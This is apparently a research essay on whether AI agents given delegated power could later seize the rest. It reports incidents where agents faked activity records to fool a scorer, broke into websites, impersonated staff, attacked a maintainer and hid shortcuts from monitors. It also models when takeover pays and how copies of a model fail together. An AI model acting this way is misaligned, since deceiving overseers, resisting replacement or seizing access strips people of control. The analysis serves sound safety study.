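Some of the agents' behaviour is harder to dismiss as individual overreach. Several risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group. The agent that started the main message board passed its work to another with a larger budget so that the project could outlast any single agent. At least a fifth of the agents studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records contained faked entries. The fakes investigators found were small trials, mostly meant to deceive the scorer rather than people, but people would have to rely on the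 same records to find out what the agents had done.

Ajeya Cotra, another investigator, wrote that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) expects that another equally large jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. A reader replied that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating and hiding information were useful for doing so.

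The reader's explanation fits the evidence better, but it isn't very comforting. An agent that needs a server for a week-long exercise has no use for it afterwards, but one with a ten-year task may try to keep it for ten years. If tasks are long enough, the people who are locked out might see little difference between overreach and a lasting hold on power.

### Gemini 4 Argon under temptation and under pressure

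Google tested its newest model, Argon, more directly for sabotage. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

A month later, another experiment with the same model had a very different result. 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, told agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics questions that did not exist, and never to stop or give up. About 40 of them began attacking the real website of Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the mathematics test. Epoch AI noticed and gave them a way to message its staff. In three hours the agents made 36,411 requests and sent 487 messages, impersonating Epoch AI employees in some of them. When the researchers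 moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one.

These results are compatible because an agent could leave the systems that monitor it alone and still break into a website to finish a job. Google looked for sabotage of those systems, while Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible job and an instruction that discouraged them from admitting that it was impossible. The false messages were aimed at people, unlike most of the deception at Hugging Face, but they still served the agents' assigned task.

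Google's result is good news about sabotage, which matters a great deal for seizure, but tests can't rule out rare cases. A model that sabotages one task in 10,000 has a 97 per cent chance of completing 300 tests without sabotaging any. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, which covers earlier versions, found that this sometimes made them act more safely and sometimes less safely. Removing phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" from the scenarios reduced sabotage, so the wording may have caused some of it.

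Most of the agents at Hugging Face joined an attack that others had started. A test that tempts one model alone could miss the tendency to join in. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a test that might catch it. The test starts a model partway through an attempt to sabotage safety research and checks whether the model continues.

### Would it happen without rivals?

Task overreach can occur without competition between companies. Suppose 35 of 100 exercises are impossible. An honest agent solves 52 of the others and reports that it is stuck on the rest. A second agent solves the same 52 and gets credit for 20 more by cheating, for a score of 72. A developer who rewards the score alone will reinforce cheating, even if it has no competitors.

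The developer can punish cheating when it finds it. If an undetected cheat earns one point, an honest admission earns nothing and a detected cheat loses P points, cheating pays as long as the chance of detection is below

1 / (1 + P).

To make cheating unprofitable, the developer has to catch at least half of the cheats if the penalty is one point, but only a tenth if it is nine points.

Penalties can also make cheating harder to detect. Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A company with no competitors could have made the same mistake.

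Competition probably makes such problems worse by giving companies more to lose if they slow down to fix them. The Hugging Face incident may be an example. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. On 4 July their activity caused an outage in the software store. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day, replaced the store on 6 July and allowed experiments to restart on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were leaving messages again. A company without rivals might have waited until it understood why the agents kept doing this, although it might also have restarted just as soon, thinking the new store had solved the problem.

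The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens of incidents of this kind that METR had documented across all the major developers. Either competition between these companies or the similar ways they train their models could explain the pattern. METR wants investigators to trace the motives behind such incidents to the conditions of training and use, but its own agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training.

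An agent can try to coerce someone even when it faces little commercial pressure at the time. Anthropic (2026) describes a case outside the laboratory in which an autonomous agent submitted a contribution to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. No rival was about to replace the agent, and the contribution would have earned it nothing.

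Competition may have a stronger effect on how far into the future agents' aims extend, because customer demand for year-long projects gives developers a reason to train agents on longer tasks. In the furniture maker's case, the agent had no reason to resist replacement when its aim covered only this week's stock, but when its aim covered ten years, resisting was worthwhile even with a 1 per cent chance of success.

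## Does power already delegated make a seizure easier?

Even a small chance of success could make it worthwhile for the furniture maker's agent to lock the company out. But an agent without any access has almost no chance. On the sequential view, people provide that access when they delegate.

### Access that nobody has to steal

Suppose that to lock a company out of its accounts, an AI agent must get control of the bank account, get control of the administrator's account, change the passwords, and finish before anyone notices. If it has a one in five chance at each of these four steps, and the steps are independent, about one attempt in 600 succeeds. If the company has already given it both accounts, only two steps are left and its chance rises to one in 25.

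Delegated access also makes misuse harder to detect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to search for passwords, and the company shut them out once it detected the agents. But a payment from the purchasing agent looks normal to the bank because the agent makes payments every day.

In his 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined a world in which AI runs the factories and data centres, writes most code, makes most trades and would fight any war. Few people would understand what these systems were doing, so other AI systems would do most of the monitoring and even the police work. He thought that if all the most sophisticated systems wanted to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed. He expects this to be true even in futures that go well, where the systems don't want to. By contrast, he thought people would probably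 have been fine if every system trained with deep learning, the method behind modern AI, had turned on them at the time of the talk.

How much delegated access helps an AI seize power depends on how broad that access is. Permission to buy timber within a monthly budget, for example, would do little to help an AI change passwords. People can also withdraw access quickly, as long as they can manage without the AI's work.

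### When switching off costs too much

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that dependence on AI leads to more dependence. The systems start by writing emails and end up supervising departments and supply chains. Once business moves at their speed, a company needs still more AI to keep up. Eventually nobody can shut AI off without immense disruption, as with the power grid, and people have lost the skills to take over its work.

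In this passage, Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI gaining power without seizing it. Armies keep their AI because they would be outmatched without it, and a series of small, sensible decisions adds up to a loss of control. They treat an AI that someone deliberately lets loose as a separate danger. Their argument bears on seizure only if dependence also makes owners slower to react to warning signs.

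Suppose the furniture maker puts the probability that its agent will lock it out at q. A lockout would cost L, and switching the agent off now would cost C. Switching off pays when

q × L > C.

Suppose a lockout by its agent would cost a company a million euros. If the company can switch the agent off and go back to ordering by hand for 10,000 euros, it should do so once it thinks a lockout is more than 1 per cent likely. If switching the agent off would stop the factory for weeks and cost 400,000 euros, it should wait until it thinks a lockout is more than 40 per cent likely. An agent can therefore act much more suspiciously before a company that depends on it has good reason to stop it.

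*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites a report from the research organisation RAND that a global internet shutdown might be necessary to stop a rogue AI. Governments, too, would want to be very sure that a shutdown was necessary before trying one.

The comparison with the power grid leaves out that a company can depend on AI without depending on a particular AI. If the furniture maker can move its purchasing to another developer's model overnight, C stays small, no matter how much of the work AI does. For now, AI systems also depend on people to maintain the computers they run on. If a seizure stopped the power stations, the AI would stop too, unless it had robots or willing people to run them.

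### Skills that are hard to win back

The furniture maker's C is also high because its buyer has forgotten how to buy timber. David Krakauer, who studies complex systems, offers a mathematical account of why such a loss can be hard to reverse. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, follows two quantities, both between 0 and 1. Competence, k, is how well a person would do the task if someone took the tool away. Reliance, x, is the share of the work she leaves to the tool. Competence changes at the rate

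r(1 − x)(τ − k) − μxk.

She gains competence from work she does herself, at a rate set by r, and loses it through work she hands over, at a rate set by μ. The ceiling τ is the tool's transparency, the fraction of its workings that she can mentally reconstruct. A map has a high τ because people can learn a town's layout from it, whereas satellite navigation does not show how it selects a route.

If r and μ are equal and x stays fixed, competence settles at (1 − x)τ. With a fully transparent tool, a buyer who does 80 per cent of the work herself ends up at 0.8, and one who does 10 per cent ends up at 0.1. If the buyer who does 80 per cent can reconstruct only 30 per cent of the tool's workings, she ends up at 0.24.

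But reliance doesn't stay fixed. It changes at the rate

βaσ(1 − x) − (α(1 − a) + ε)x.

Here a is the tool's availability, and σ rises steeply from 0 towards 1 when competence drops below a threshold. The other parameters, α, β and ε, set the speeds. People who have lost some skill hand over more work, then lose more skill as a result.

This feedback gives the model two stable states over a range of availability, one competent and one dependent. With Krakauer's settings, someone who never learned the task becomes dependent once availability passes about 0.38, while a well-trained person stays competent until about 0.87. After that, availability has to drop far lower before the skill returns, because a person who can no longer do the work will still use the tool whenever she can. If the furniture maker turned its agent off every Friday, the buyer might leave Friday's orders until Monday.

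Krakauer also models how people could stop setting the goals. If they are unsure what to aim for, and the tool remembers and carries out plans at least as well as they do and is better at choosing what to pursue, they get results fastest by letting it choose. The furniture maker's managers might stop asking for cheap oak and start asking what the company should make next year. They could not easily take that choice back if the reasoning behind it were too large for anyone to learn. This is delegation, because they would have given up the choice willingly, but few people would notice if the agent's aims later changed.

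Some parts of this model have better evidence than others. Krakauer cites a review of 53 studies in which skills declined by about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice. He rates the evidence for two stable states as only moderate and indirect, and proposes testing for them by making a tool more available to a group of people and then less. The thresholds of 0.38 and 0.87 come from the model's settings, and nobody has measured them in a workplace.

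A company whose staff have lost a skill can also hire people who have it, provided other companies have kept it. If every furniture maker in a country had dismissed its buyers, there would be no buyers to hire. Krakauer's version for whole populations again has two stable outcomes, in which either nearly everyone keeps the skill or nearly everyone hands the work over.

### Copies that fail together

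A company that can't check its AI agent itself might use other AI systems to do so, but this works only if they don't share the agent's faults. Suppose ten systems run a factory, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being misaligned. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 40 per cent, but the chance that all ten are is about one in ten trillion. If they are copies of one model, both chances are 5 per cent. Using copies makes it less likely that any system is misaligned, but if one is, they all are, and no aligned system is left to report the problem.

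The Hugging Face attack, in which nearly all the agents ran on one model, shows how similarly copies of a model can act. Salib and Goldstein think copies that have identical goals and can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker.

In a 2025 essay on when AI systems have reason to seek power, Carlsmith writes that copies of a selfish model might each want power for themselves, just as clones of a ruthless egoist would be rivals. But he also expects different models to have similar faults, because companies train them in similar ways. Such models could do harm together without planning it. For example, if one company's model goes rogue and the authorities turn to another company's model for help, that one may go rogue too.

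Christiano compares the situation to a coup. A system that expects to act alone behaves well, because otherwise the others will stop it. If it expects the others to join, it has much less to fear. Suppose 100 systems run a country's infrastructure. One will join a seizure if it sees one other system taking part, the next if it sees two, and so on up to 99. The last will act alone if a war breaks out. If war comes, all 100 join the seizure, one after another. But if the system that needed to see one other had needed to see two, only the system that acted first would have taken part. All 100 behave perfectly in peacetime in both cases, so watching them then would not show how many would join in a war.

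### Two stories of how it might happen

Christiano had told a fuller version of this story four years earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). The second part of that essay argues that developers keep whatever performs well in training, and that a system that seeks influence will perform well because good work earns it more influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default. One reason for hope is that training changes a system gradually, so the system may learn to do roughly the right thing before it is capable enough to benefit from pretending to.

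At first the influence-seeking systems make money for their owners and give sensible advice. Occasionally one fails badly. An automated company might disappear with the money, or a police system might start seizing resources to avoid being shut down. If people are good at catching small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one, which might have persuaded them to pay for a proper solution.

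In Christiano's scenario, people eventually depend on AI so much that they couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. Until then, good behaviour is the systems' best way to gain influence. Afterwards, they have less reason to behave well because they can expect to keep their influence after a collapse. During a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, a few systems fail, and the disruption spreads to others. Christiano also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order that nobody carries out, and their attempt to respond depends on the same AI systems.

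In this story, delegation gives AI systems their influence and creates the point after which people can't recover. But the story requires training to produce systems that seek influence. If that rarely happens, people could become just as dependent on AI without any system exploiting their dependence. One reader thought the story sounded too peaceful, since by then any serious army would consist of robots and the systems could simply use force.

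Ajeya Cotra, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, told a more compressed story in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). A company called Magma trains a model called Alex by having people rate its work on many kinds of task. When the raters are wrong, Alex scores higher by telling them what they already believe. It learns to get high ratings, which in the laboratory looks almost the same as being honest and helpful.

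Magma then sets hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on research. They improve computer chips, software and themselves so quickly that the staff can judge them only by crude signs, such as whether profits are rising. At some point, seizing control of the ratings becomes likely enough to succeed that it is a better strategy for the copies than earning good ratings. If they try too early and Magma punishes them, they may learn to be more patient.

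Cotra argues that a takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, their training method keeps working as models grow, and they take only the obvious precautions. She assumes the racing and the limited precautions to see what would follow, without claiming that either is true, and she considers this exact scenario very unlikely.

The stories differ in how much delegation they require. Christiano's systems have to be running much of the economy before they can seize power. In Cotra's story, Alex gets most of its power from what it invents, so the only delegation really needed is Magma's decision to hand over its research. If Cotra is closer to the truth, how AI companies supervise their own research matters far more than whether a furniture maker keeps its buyer. At Anthropic, research is already moving to AI quickly.

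### The more an AI holds, the less it can win

So far, everything people delegate has made a seizure easier. But an AI that already has a lot of power also has a lot to lose. Let d be the share of all power that it holds and p its chance of success if it tries to take the rest. Success gives it everything and failure leaves it with nothing. An attempt is therefore worth p on average, while waiting is worth d, and the AI gains by trying only when

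p > d.

Here is how this might look as people delegate more, with purely illustrative numbers:

| | Share it holds (d) | Chance of success (p) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little delegated | 10% | 2% | Wait |
| Half delegated | 50% | 70% | Try |
| Nearly everything delegated | 90% | 85% | Wait |

An AI with little delegated power is too weak to win, and one that already holds 90 per cent would be risking that to gain the last 10. On these numbers, the danger of a seizure is greatest when people have delegated about half their power, because the AI's access and people's dependence on it have then raised its chance of success faster than its share of power.

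In the model, the AI values power in proportion to its share, knows its chances, can try to seize power only once and has no scruples. A struggle destroys nothing, and people never take back what the AI holds if it waits. Small changes to these assumptions can reverse the results. If the AI instead values a share by its square root, each extra bit of power matters less to it than the one before. Half of all power is then worth 0.71 to it, slightly more than a 70 per cent chance of everything, and it waits in all three cases. If it still values power in proportion to its share but sees a 10 per cent chance that people will take everything back, holding 90 per cent is worth only 81 per cent, and it does better by trying.

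How to interpret the AI's good behaviour also depends on its chance of a successful seizure. At 2 per cent, it may be behaving well while it waits for better odds, as Alex does. Its owners might see years of flawless service and delegate more, which would improve its odds.

Carlsmith's essay describes motives that the model leaves out. His example is an employee who has an even chance of getting away with stealing $10 million from her company, but would have to live on the run afterwards. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present job, wants the money, minds lying and stealing, and fears getting caught. Of these, only her liking for her job resembles d. An AI that strongly objects to deceiving people might leave its owners in charge even if p were well above d.

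These restraints weaken as seizure gets easier. Carlsmith points out that an AI almost certain to win needn't worry about failure, and that if it has many ways to win, it can probably find one its scruples allow. In the share model, an AI with a 99 per cent chance of success would wait only if its share were already more than 99 per cent.

Other AI systems can also restrain a system from seizing power. Suppose ten systems with different aims could seize power together and would divide it equally. A system that already holds 15 per cent would end up with 10 per cent, so it has no reason to join. This restraint doesn't apply to ten copies that share one aim, because they don't have to divide the power.

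### Holding power for someone else

The restraint in the model depends on what it means for an AI to hold a share of power. The furniture maker's agent may control the whole purchasing budget, but it has to spend it on what the company wants. If the agent secretly wants full warehouses and the company wants empty ones, the budget is no use to the agent unless it disobeys. Ordinary delegation therefore raises a misaligned agent's p while leaving its d close to zero.

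Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think current law makes this worse. An AI system is its developer's property, so the developer owns all of its time and everything it earns, and has every reason to switch off a system whose aims differ from its own. They describe the result as a game in which humans and AI can either attack each other or leave each other alone. An attack means an attempt to disempower the other side permanently. The numbers are arbitrary, and only their order matters:

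| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Attacking is therefore always better for the AI, and by the same reasoning for the humans, so they face a prisoner's dilemma in which both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

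Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. An AI could then sell people a cancer treatment in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Each trade would leave both sides better off, and a war would end all future trades, so both sides would have a reason to avoid one. They argue that a right not to be switched off would do less to prevent war, because it benefits the AI only at people's expense and the AI couldn't trust people to keep honouring it.

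Trade does not guarantee peace, because a side that expects to be attacked still does best by attacking first. Another drawback of the proposal is that an AI with property can buy weapons and influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI will compare what it could win by attacking with what it would get from continued trade, so a good chance of winning is not enough to make it attack. In the share model, rights raise both d and p, and they help only if d keeps up with p. To slow the growth of p, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to copy or improve themselves or to keep their activities private. They also concede that an AI would have no reason to trade if it could win with almost no losses and do without human work.

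War also destroys resources, which gives both sides a reason to compromise. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives them more. If the AI's chance of winning is 70 per cent, as in the middle row of the share model, it can expect 56 per cent from a war and humans can expect 24. Both then prefer peace if the AI holds between 56 and 76 per cent. If it held only 50 per cent, it would still attack, so people would have to give it more than half of everything to keep the peace.

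### Bargains that neither side can trust

Such a division lasts only while the balance of power stays roughly the same. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), a study of wars between states, Robert Powell argued that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war because a side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later. In *Will AI and humanity go to war*, Goldstein (2025) expects this problem to be especially serious between AI and humans. He also expects the two sides to misjudge each other's strength because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

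Suppose people know that an AI's chance of a successful seizure is 2 per cent now and will be 70 per cent in three years. They have good reason to switch it off while they still can. If the AI expects them to do so, it gains nothing by waiting, and even a 2 per cent chance is better than none. In the share model, waiting was the better choice at this stage, but only because the model assumed that the AI would keep its 10 per cent share.

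A deal could leave both sides better off. The furniture maker might offer its agent a small permanent budget to keep some warehouses full, in return for handing over the passwords and leaving quietly. But once the agent had handed them over, the company could cancel the budget, and under current law the agent could not sue.

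## Are delegation and seizure two stages or two rival explanations?

The furniture maker could lose control of its purchasing without any quarrel over passwords. Suppose its agent obeys every order, but the suppliers, the bank and the customers also use agents, and the agents deal with one another faster than anyone can follow. The managers still give instructions, but fewer and fewer of those instructions make any difference. Some writers think humanity could lose control in this way without any AI seizing power.

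### Losing control when nobody takes it

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues make the best-known case for this in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people. A company that treats its workers badly may lose them, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work instead, much of this pressure to serve people disappears. Voting and consumer choice also weaken, and a loss of influence in one area can lead to losses in the others. For example, a company without employees might spend its profits lobbying for laws that benefit such companies.

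This account is compatible with the sequential view, because gradual disempowerment could do harm without a takeover and still make a takeover more likely. In an online discussion of the paper, one co-author said that gradual disempowerment was interesting partly because it increases the risk of a takeover, much as races between AI developers do. The co-author admitted that the paper hadn't spelled out this connection and warned that the other authors might not agree.

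The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) draws a different distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity never recovers. She calls it decisive if a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe, and accumulative if many smaller harms from many AI systems weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse.

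Suppose a society can absorb a shock of up to 100 units, and each smaller harm reduces that limit by five. At first, it can survive a blackout that causes a shock of 40 units. After 13 smaller harms, the limit is 35, and the same blackout would make the society collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Faked news, insecure household devices, surveillance and mass unemployment have destroyed much of people's trust in institutions. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out and regional conflicts grow into wars.

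No AI ends up in charge in this scenario, so it differs from gradual disempowerment, although both are slow. It is compatible with the sequential view, because an attempted seizure could be the triggering event. The decisive hypothesis is compatible with that view too, because it assumes that the AI can reach the world's infrastructure, which people might have connected to it willingly. Kasirzadeh distinguishes catastrophes by how they develop, whereas delegation and seizure differ in whether people agreed to give up power.

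*The Veto Variable* (2026) comes closer to treating the two as rivals. It describes gradual drift and optimisation by a single agent as independent routes to the same outcome, in which people keep their authority on paper but can't enforce it. It concludes that this outcome should concern us more than any particular route. But if delegation leads to seizure, the route matters too, because slowing delegation would also make seizure less likely.

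### Decisions given and decisions taken

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024), by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, combines delegation and seizure in five steps:

1. AI systems become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People therefore give them most decisions where competence matters.
3. AI systems can often make other decisions that nobody gave them, because they are good enough at decisions to manipulate situations.
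4. If AI systems make most decisions, humans lose control of the future.
5. A future that humans don't control will be bad by human standards.

In this case, AI's share of decisions is the sum of those people give away and those AI takes. If people hand over 60 per cent of important decisions and AI systems take another 15 per cent uninvited, people are left with 25 per cent. On the sequential view, handing over the 60 per cent also made it easier for AI to take the 15 per cent.

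The main counterargument AI Impacts lists is that people don't generally lose power by owning software far superior to them, even if it makes many "decisions" while carrying out their wishes. Google Maps plans better routes than most drivers, but drivers still decide where to go. This is a good objection to the fourth step when people delegate decisions to obedient software, but it applies less to software that doesn't do what its owner wants.

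Other writers describe delegation followed by seizure but explain the delegation differently. AI Impacts quotes the researcher Richard Ngo, who describes AI systems that deceive people into thinking it is safe to deploy them widely, then use their positions to disempower people. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reads Cotra's story of Alex in the same way. In these accounts, people delegate because the AI has misled them, which could happen even to a company with no competitors.

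Cotra compares the problem to that of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. He can use interviews and work trials to see who seems competent, but a dishonest candidate can do just as well in them as an honest one. He has to delegate because he can't run the company himself, whether or not any rival is catching up.

### Power for AI or for a few people?

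The researcher Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing versions of the thesis either depend on misaligned AI or leave some humans in power. If AI did all the work, people would no longer earn wages, but the AI systems and factories would still have owners. Suppose the furniture maker pays its staff 700,000 euros a year and its owners 300,000. If agents replaced the staff and the computing cost 200,000 euros, the furniture maker's owners would get 800,000 and the owners of the computers would get 200,000. The workers would be much worse off, but people would still receive all the money.

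Davidson thinks people might keep most of the wealth even if AI systems earned wages. Developers could make more copies until competition pushed wages down to the cost of running the AIs, or governments could tax the wages heavily.

He makes a similar argument about governments. A few dozen people lead the most powerful states and AI companies. If their AI systems were aligned, truthful advisers could warn them that they were about to lose power, and they would have every reason to cooperate to prevent it, but ordinary citizens might still lose their influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* likewise treats control as relative, since one group can be in control while another has lost it.

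Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Another participant in the debate put gradual disempowerment or extreme concentration of power at about 40 per cent, and a direct takeover by scheming AI at about 10 per cent. These estimates are hard to compare because the 40 per cent includes cases where a few people hold all the power, which Davidson counts separately.

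Kulveit replied that people could lose out even if AI did what its developers wanted. People who live on income from property or taxes need the state to keep working in their interest, because that income depends on the state enforcing the rules. A co-author added that someone with wages can live on them if she loses her savings, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

Kulveit also doesn't expect people with formal power to keep real power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in His Majesty's name, but the King has very little say in how the government spends it. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution rather than the people who nominally lead it. Davidson asked why those people wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals.

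A reader objected that British kings had not lost their power quietly. Parliament had Charles I beheaded, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave up powers partly because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. By analogy, AI systems might seize power violently in a few countries, and other governments would then surrender to theirs without a fight. Seizure in one country would lead to a transfer of power in the next, which reverses the order in the sequential view. It is doubtful that such a surrender counts as delegation, since the governments would be acting under threat.

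The discussion then moved closer to the sequential view. Another co-author said the thesis was hardly weakened by its dependence on misalignment, since existing systems aren't aligned. Davidson answered that the thesis was better understood as "competitive pressure to hand off to misaligned AI", and that he accepted it in that form. The co-author added that the pressure could persist even after researchers had solved alignment if the solution made AI systems perform much worse, because competition would then stop companies from adopting it.

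Suppose an aligned purchasing agent earns the furniture maker 100,000 euros a year and passes on all of it. A misaligned one earns 300,000 but spends 180,000 on timber nobody wants, leaving the company 120,000. The company gains 20,000 euros by choosing the misaligned agent. If every company did the same, people would control 40 per cent of what the agents earned instead of all of it. Davidson's attempt to strengthen the thesis includes agents that keep more than 99 per cent of what they earn for their own purposes.

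This is still delegation as long as the company knows about the unwanted timber and accepts it. It becomes seizure if the agent stops the company from replacing it with a better one. Davidson's version therefore explains how misaligned agents could come to hold a lot of power, but it doesn't require them to seek more or to resist losing it.

Davidson also doubts that companies would keep using mildly misaligned AI for long, because they would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. If these systems were aligned well enough, each generation would make the next one safer. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work while pretending to help, which would itself be a way of holding on to power. He allows for a middle case in which the systems earn good scores without solving the problem but hide nothing. Apart from that case, delegation to mildly misaligned AI would tend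 to end in safety or in conflict, so the sequential view would describe one of two possible endings.

Delegation could also make a seizure more harmful without making it more likely. In the same discussion, a co-author noted that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large share of their citizens, and agreed with a reader that this depends on the economy needing people. An AI that had seized power would have less reason to keep people alive if other AI systems already did all the work.

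### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios, such as those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and his colleagues, leave out much of how societies respond. In these scenarios, technology advances and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička points out that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Their predictions may also change the outcome. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of advanced AI could likewise cause major social conflict before the AI exists, which Jedlička calls a social singularity.

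Jedlička goes too far in saying that these scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. Kasirzadeh's sketch of the accumulative path includes temporary recoveries, and she expects society's existing ability to correct itself to weaken over time.

The general point seems right, though. Boeing returned authority over the 737 MAX to pilots, and OpenAI restricted its agents after they broke into its systems. In both cases people responded to a failure they could see, but they may find it harder to organise against a purchasing agent that saves money every month while the buyer forgets how to do her job.

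Opposition might stop delegation early, while it is still easy to reverse. It could also make a conflict start sooner, since an AI has less reason to wait if it expects people to take its power back.

Davidson also relies on people responding. He argues that gradual disempowerment is less urgent than a sudden takeover because people can study it and deal with it as it unfolds. This argument is less reassuring if the sequential view is correct. The furniture maker might watch its dependence grow for five years, but its chance to respond would end on the day its agent could lock it out.

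### Other orders of events

An AI might seize power inside the laboratory that trained it, before customers had delegated anything to it. Investigators could test this against the sequential view by looking at how agents in serious incidents got their access. If the sequential view is right, most of them will have abused accounts and budgets that people had given them. Break-ins by agents with few permissions would be better evidence for an early seizure inside a laboratory. So would a growing gap between the models that laboratories use internally and those they sell, because the most capable systems would then have no outside customers.

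The attack on Hugging Face fits the laboratory account better. The agents were taking a test, and they found the passwords themselves. But OpenAI had let tens of thousands of them run without close supervision, which was a kind of delegation. If a laboratory hands its research to AI and then loses control, the sequential view is right about that laboratory, even if the rest of the economy has delegated very little.

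Delegation might also never lead to seizure. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models how a person could lose control to an AI that only gives advice, as her reliance on it changes, which would not require agents. Matthew Barnett, commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment*, asked whether a peaceful loss of human power might be good, noting that the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution and few people regret it. The comparison is a little too comforting, since aristocrats lost their position to other humans. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people would be unlikely to survive their disempowerment for long.

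Agents that give up power when people ask for it would be evidence for this outcome. Suppose the sequential view predicted that agents would resist one replacement in 100. If companies replaced 500 agents without resistance, the prediction would look doubtful, because the chance of that if it were correct would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. But this test should count only replacements that the agents had a realistic chance of preventing.

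People could also use obedient AI to seize power for themselves. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that a small elite could come to control the world's political and economic decisions, gradually as well as through a coup. AI would make a coup easier because the plotters would need fewer people to cooperate. If a plot requires 100 officers and each has a 5 per cent chance of warning the government, the chance that nobody does is only 0.6 per cent. Using drones that obey every order instead of officers would remove the risk that one of them warns the government.

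This explanation would gain support if the worst incidents involved agents carrying out their owners' illegal orders rather than acting against their owners' wishes, or if agents became more obedient while fewer people controlled them. Greater obedience would make the sequential view less likely, because that view requires agents that disobey, but obedient agents would help anyone who wanted to use AI to take power.

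### Multiplying the links

The sequential view is right only if all five of its links hold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) says that each step in a path to catastrophe needs its own argument, because evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole path. For example, delegation alone doesn't lead to permanent disempowerment if people can still replace the AI or revise the arrangement.

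To find the chance that the whole chain holds, multiply the chance of each link, assuming that all the earlier links hold. The numbers here are only an illustration:

| Link | Chance if the earlier links hold | Chance that the chain holds so far |
|---|---|---|
| Agents outperform tools | 90% | 90% |
| Firms and states remove oversight | 80% | 72% |
| Competition favours goal-directed systems | 70% | 50% |
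| Some of these systems are misaligned and seek power | 50% | 25% |
| Delegated power helps them take the rest | 60% | 15% |

The weakest link has a 50 per cent chance of holding, but the whole chain has only a 15 per cent chance. The chain's probability comes from multiplying the probabilities of its links, so it can be as likely as its weakest link only if every other link is certain.

Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier links hold, and this affects the result. Suppose someone gives power-seeking AI a 30 per cent chance of appearing in general, but a 50 per cent chance if competition favours goal-directed systems. Using 30 per cent in the table would count the doubt about goal-directed systems twice and reduce the result to 9 per cent. Splitting an argument into more steps can also make it look weaker than it is. Twenty steps with a 90 per cent chance each give only 12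 per cent, so anyone who adds steps should check whether the later ones are nearly certain once the earlier ones hold.

Apollo Research's version of the argument leaves out the third link, so fewer links have to hold. If the remaining links are just as likely to hold as before, the product of their probabilities rises from 15 to 22 per cent.

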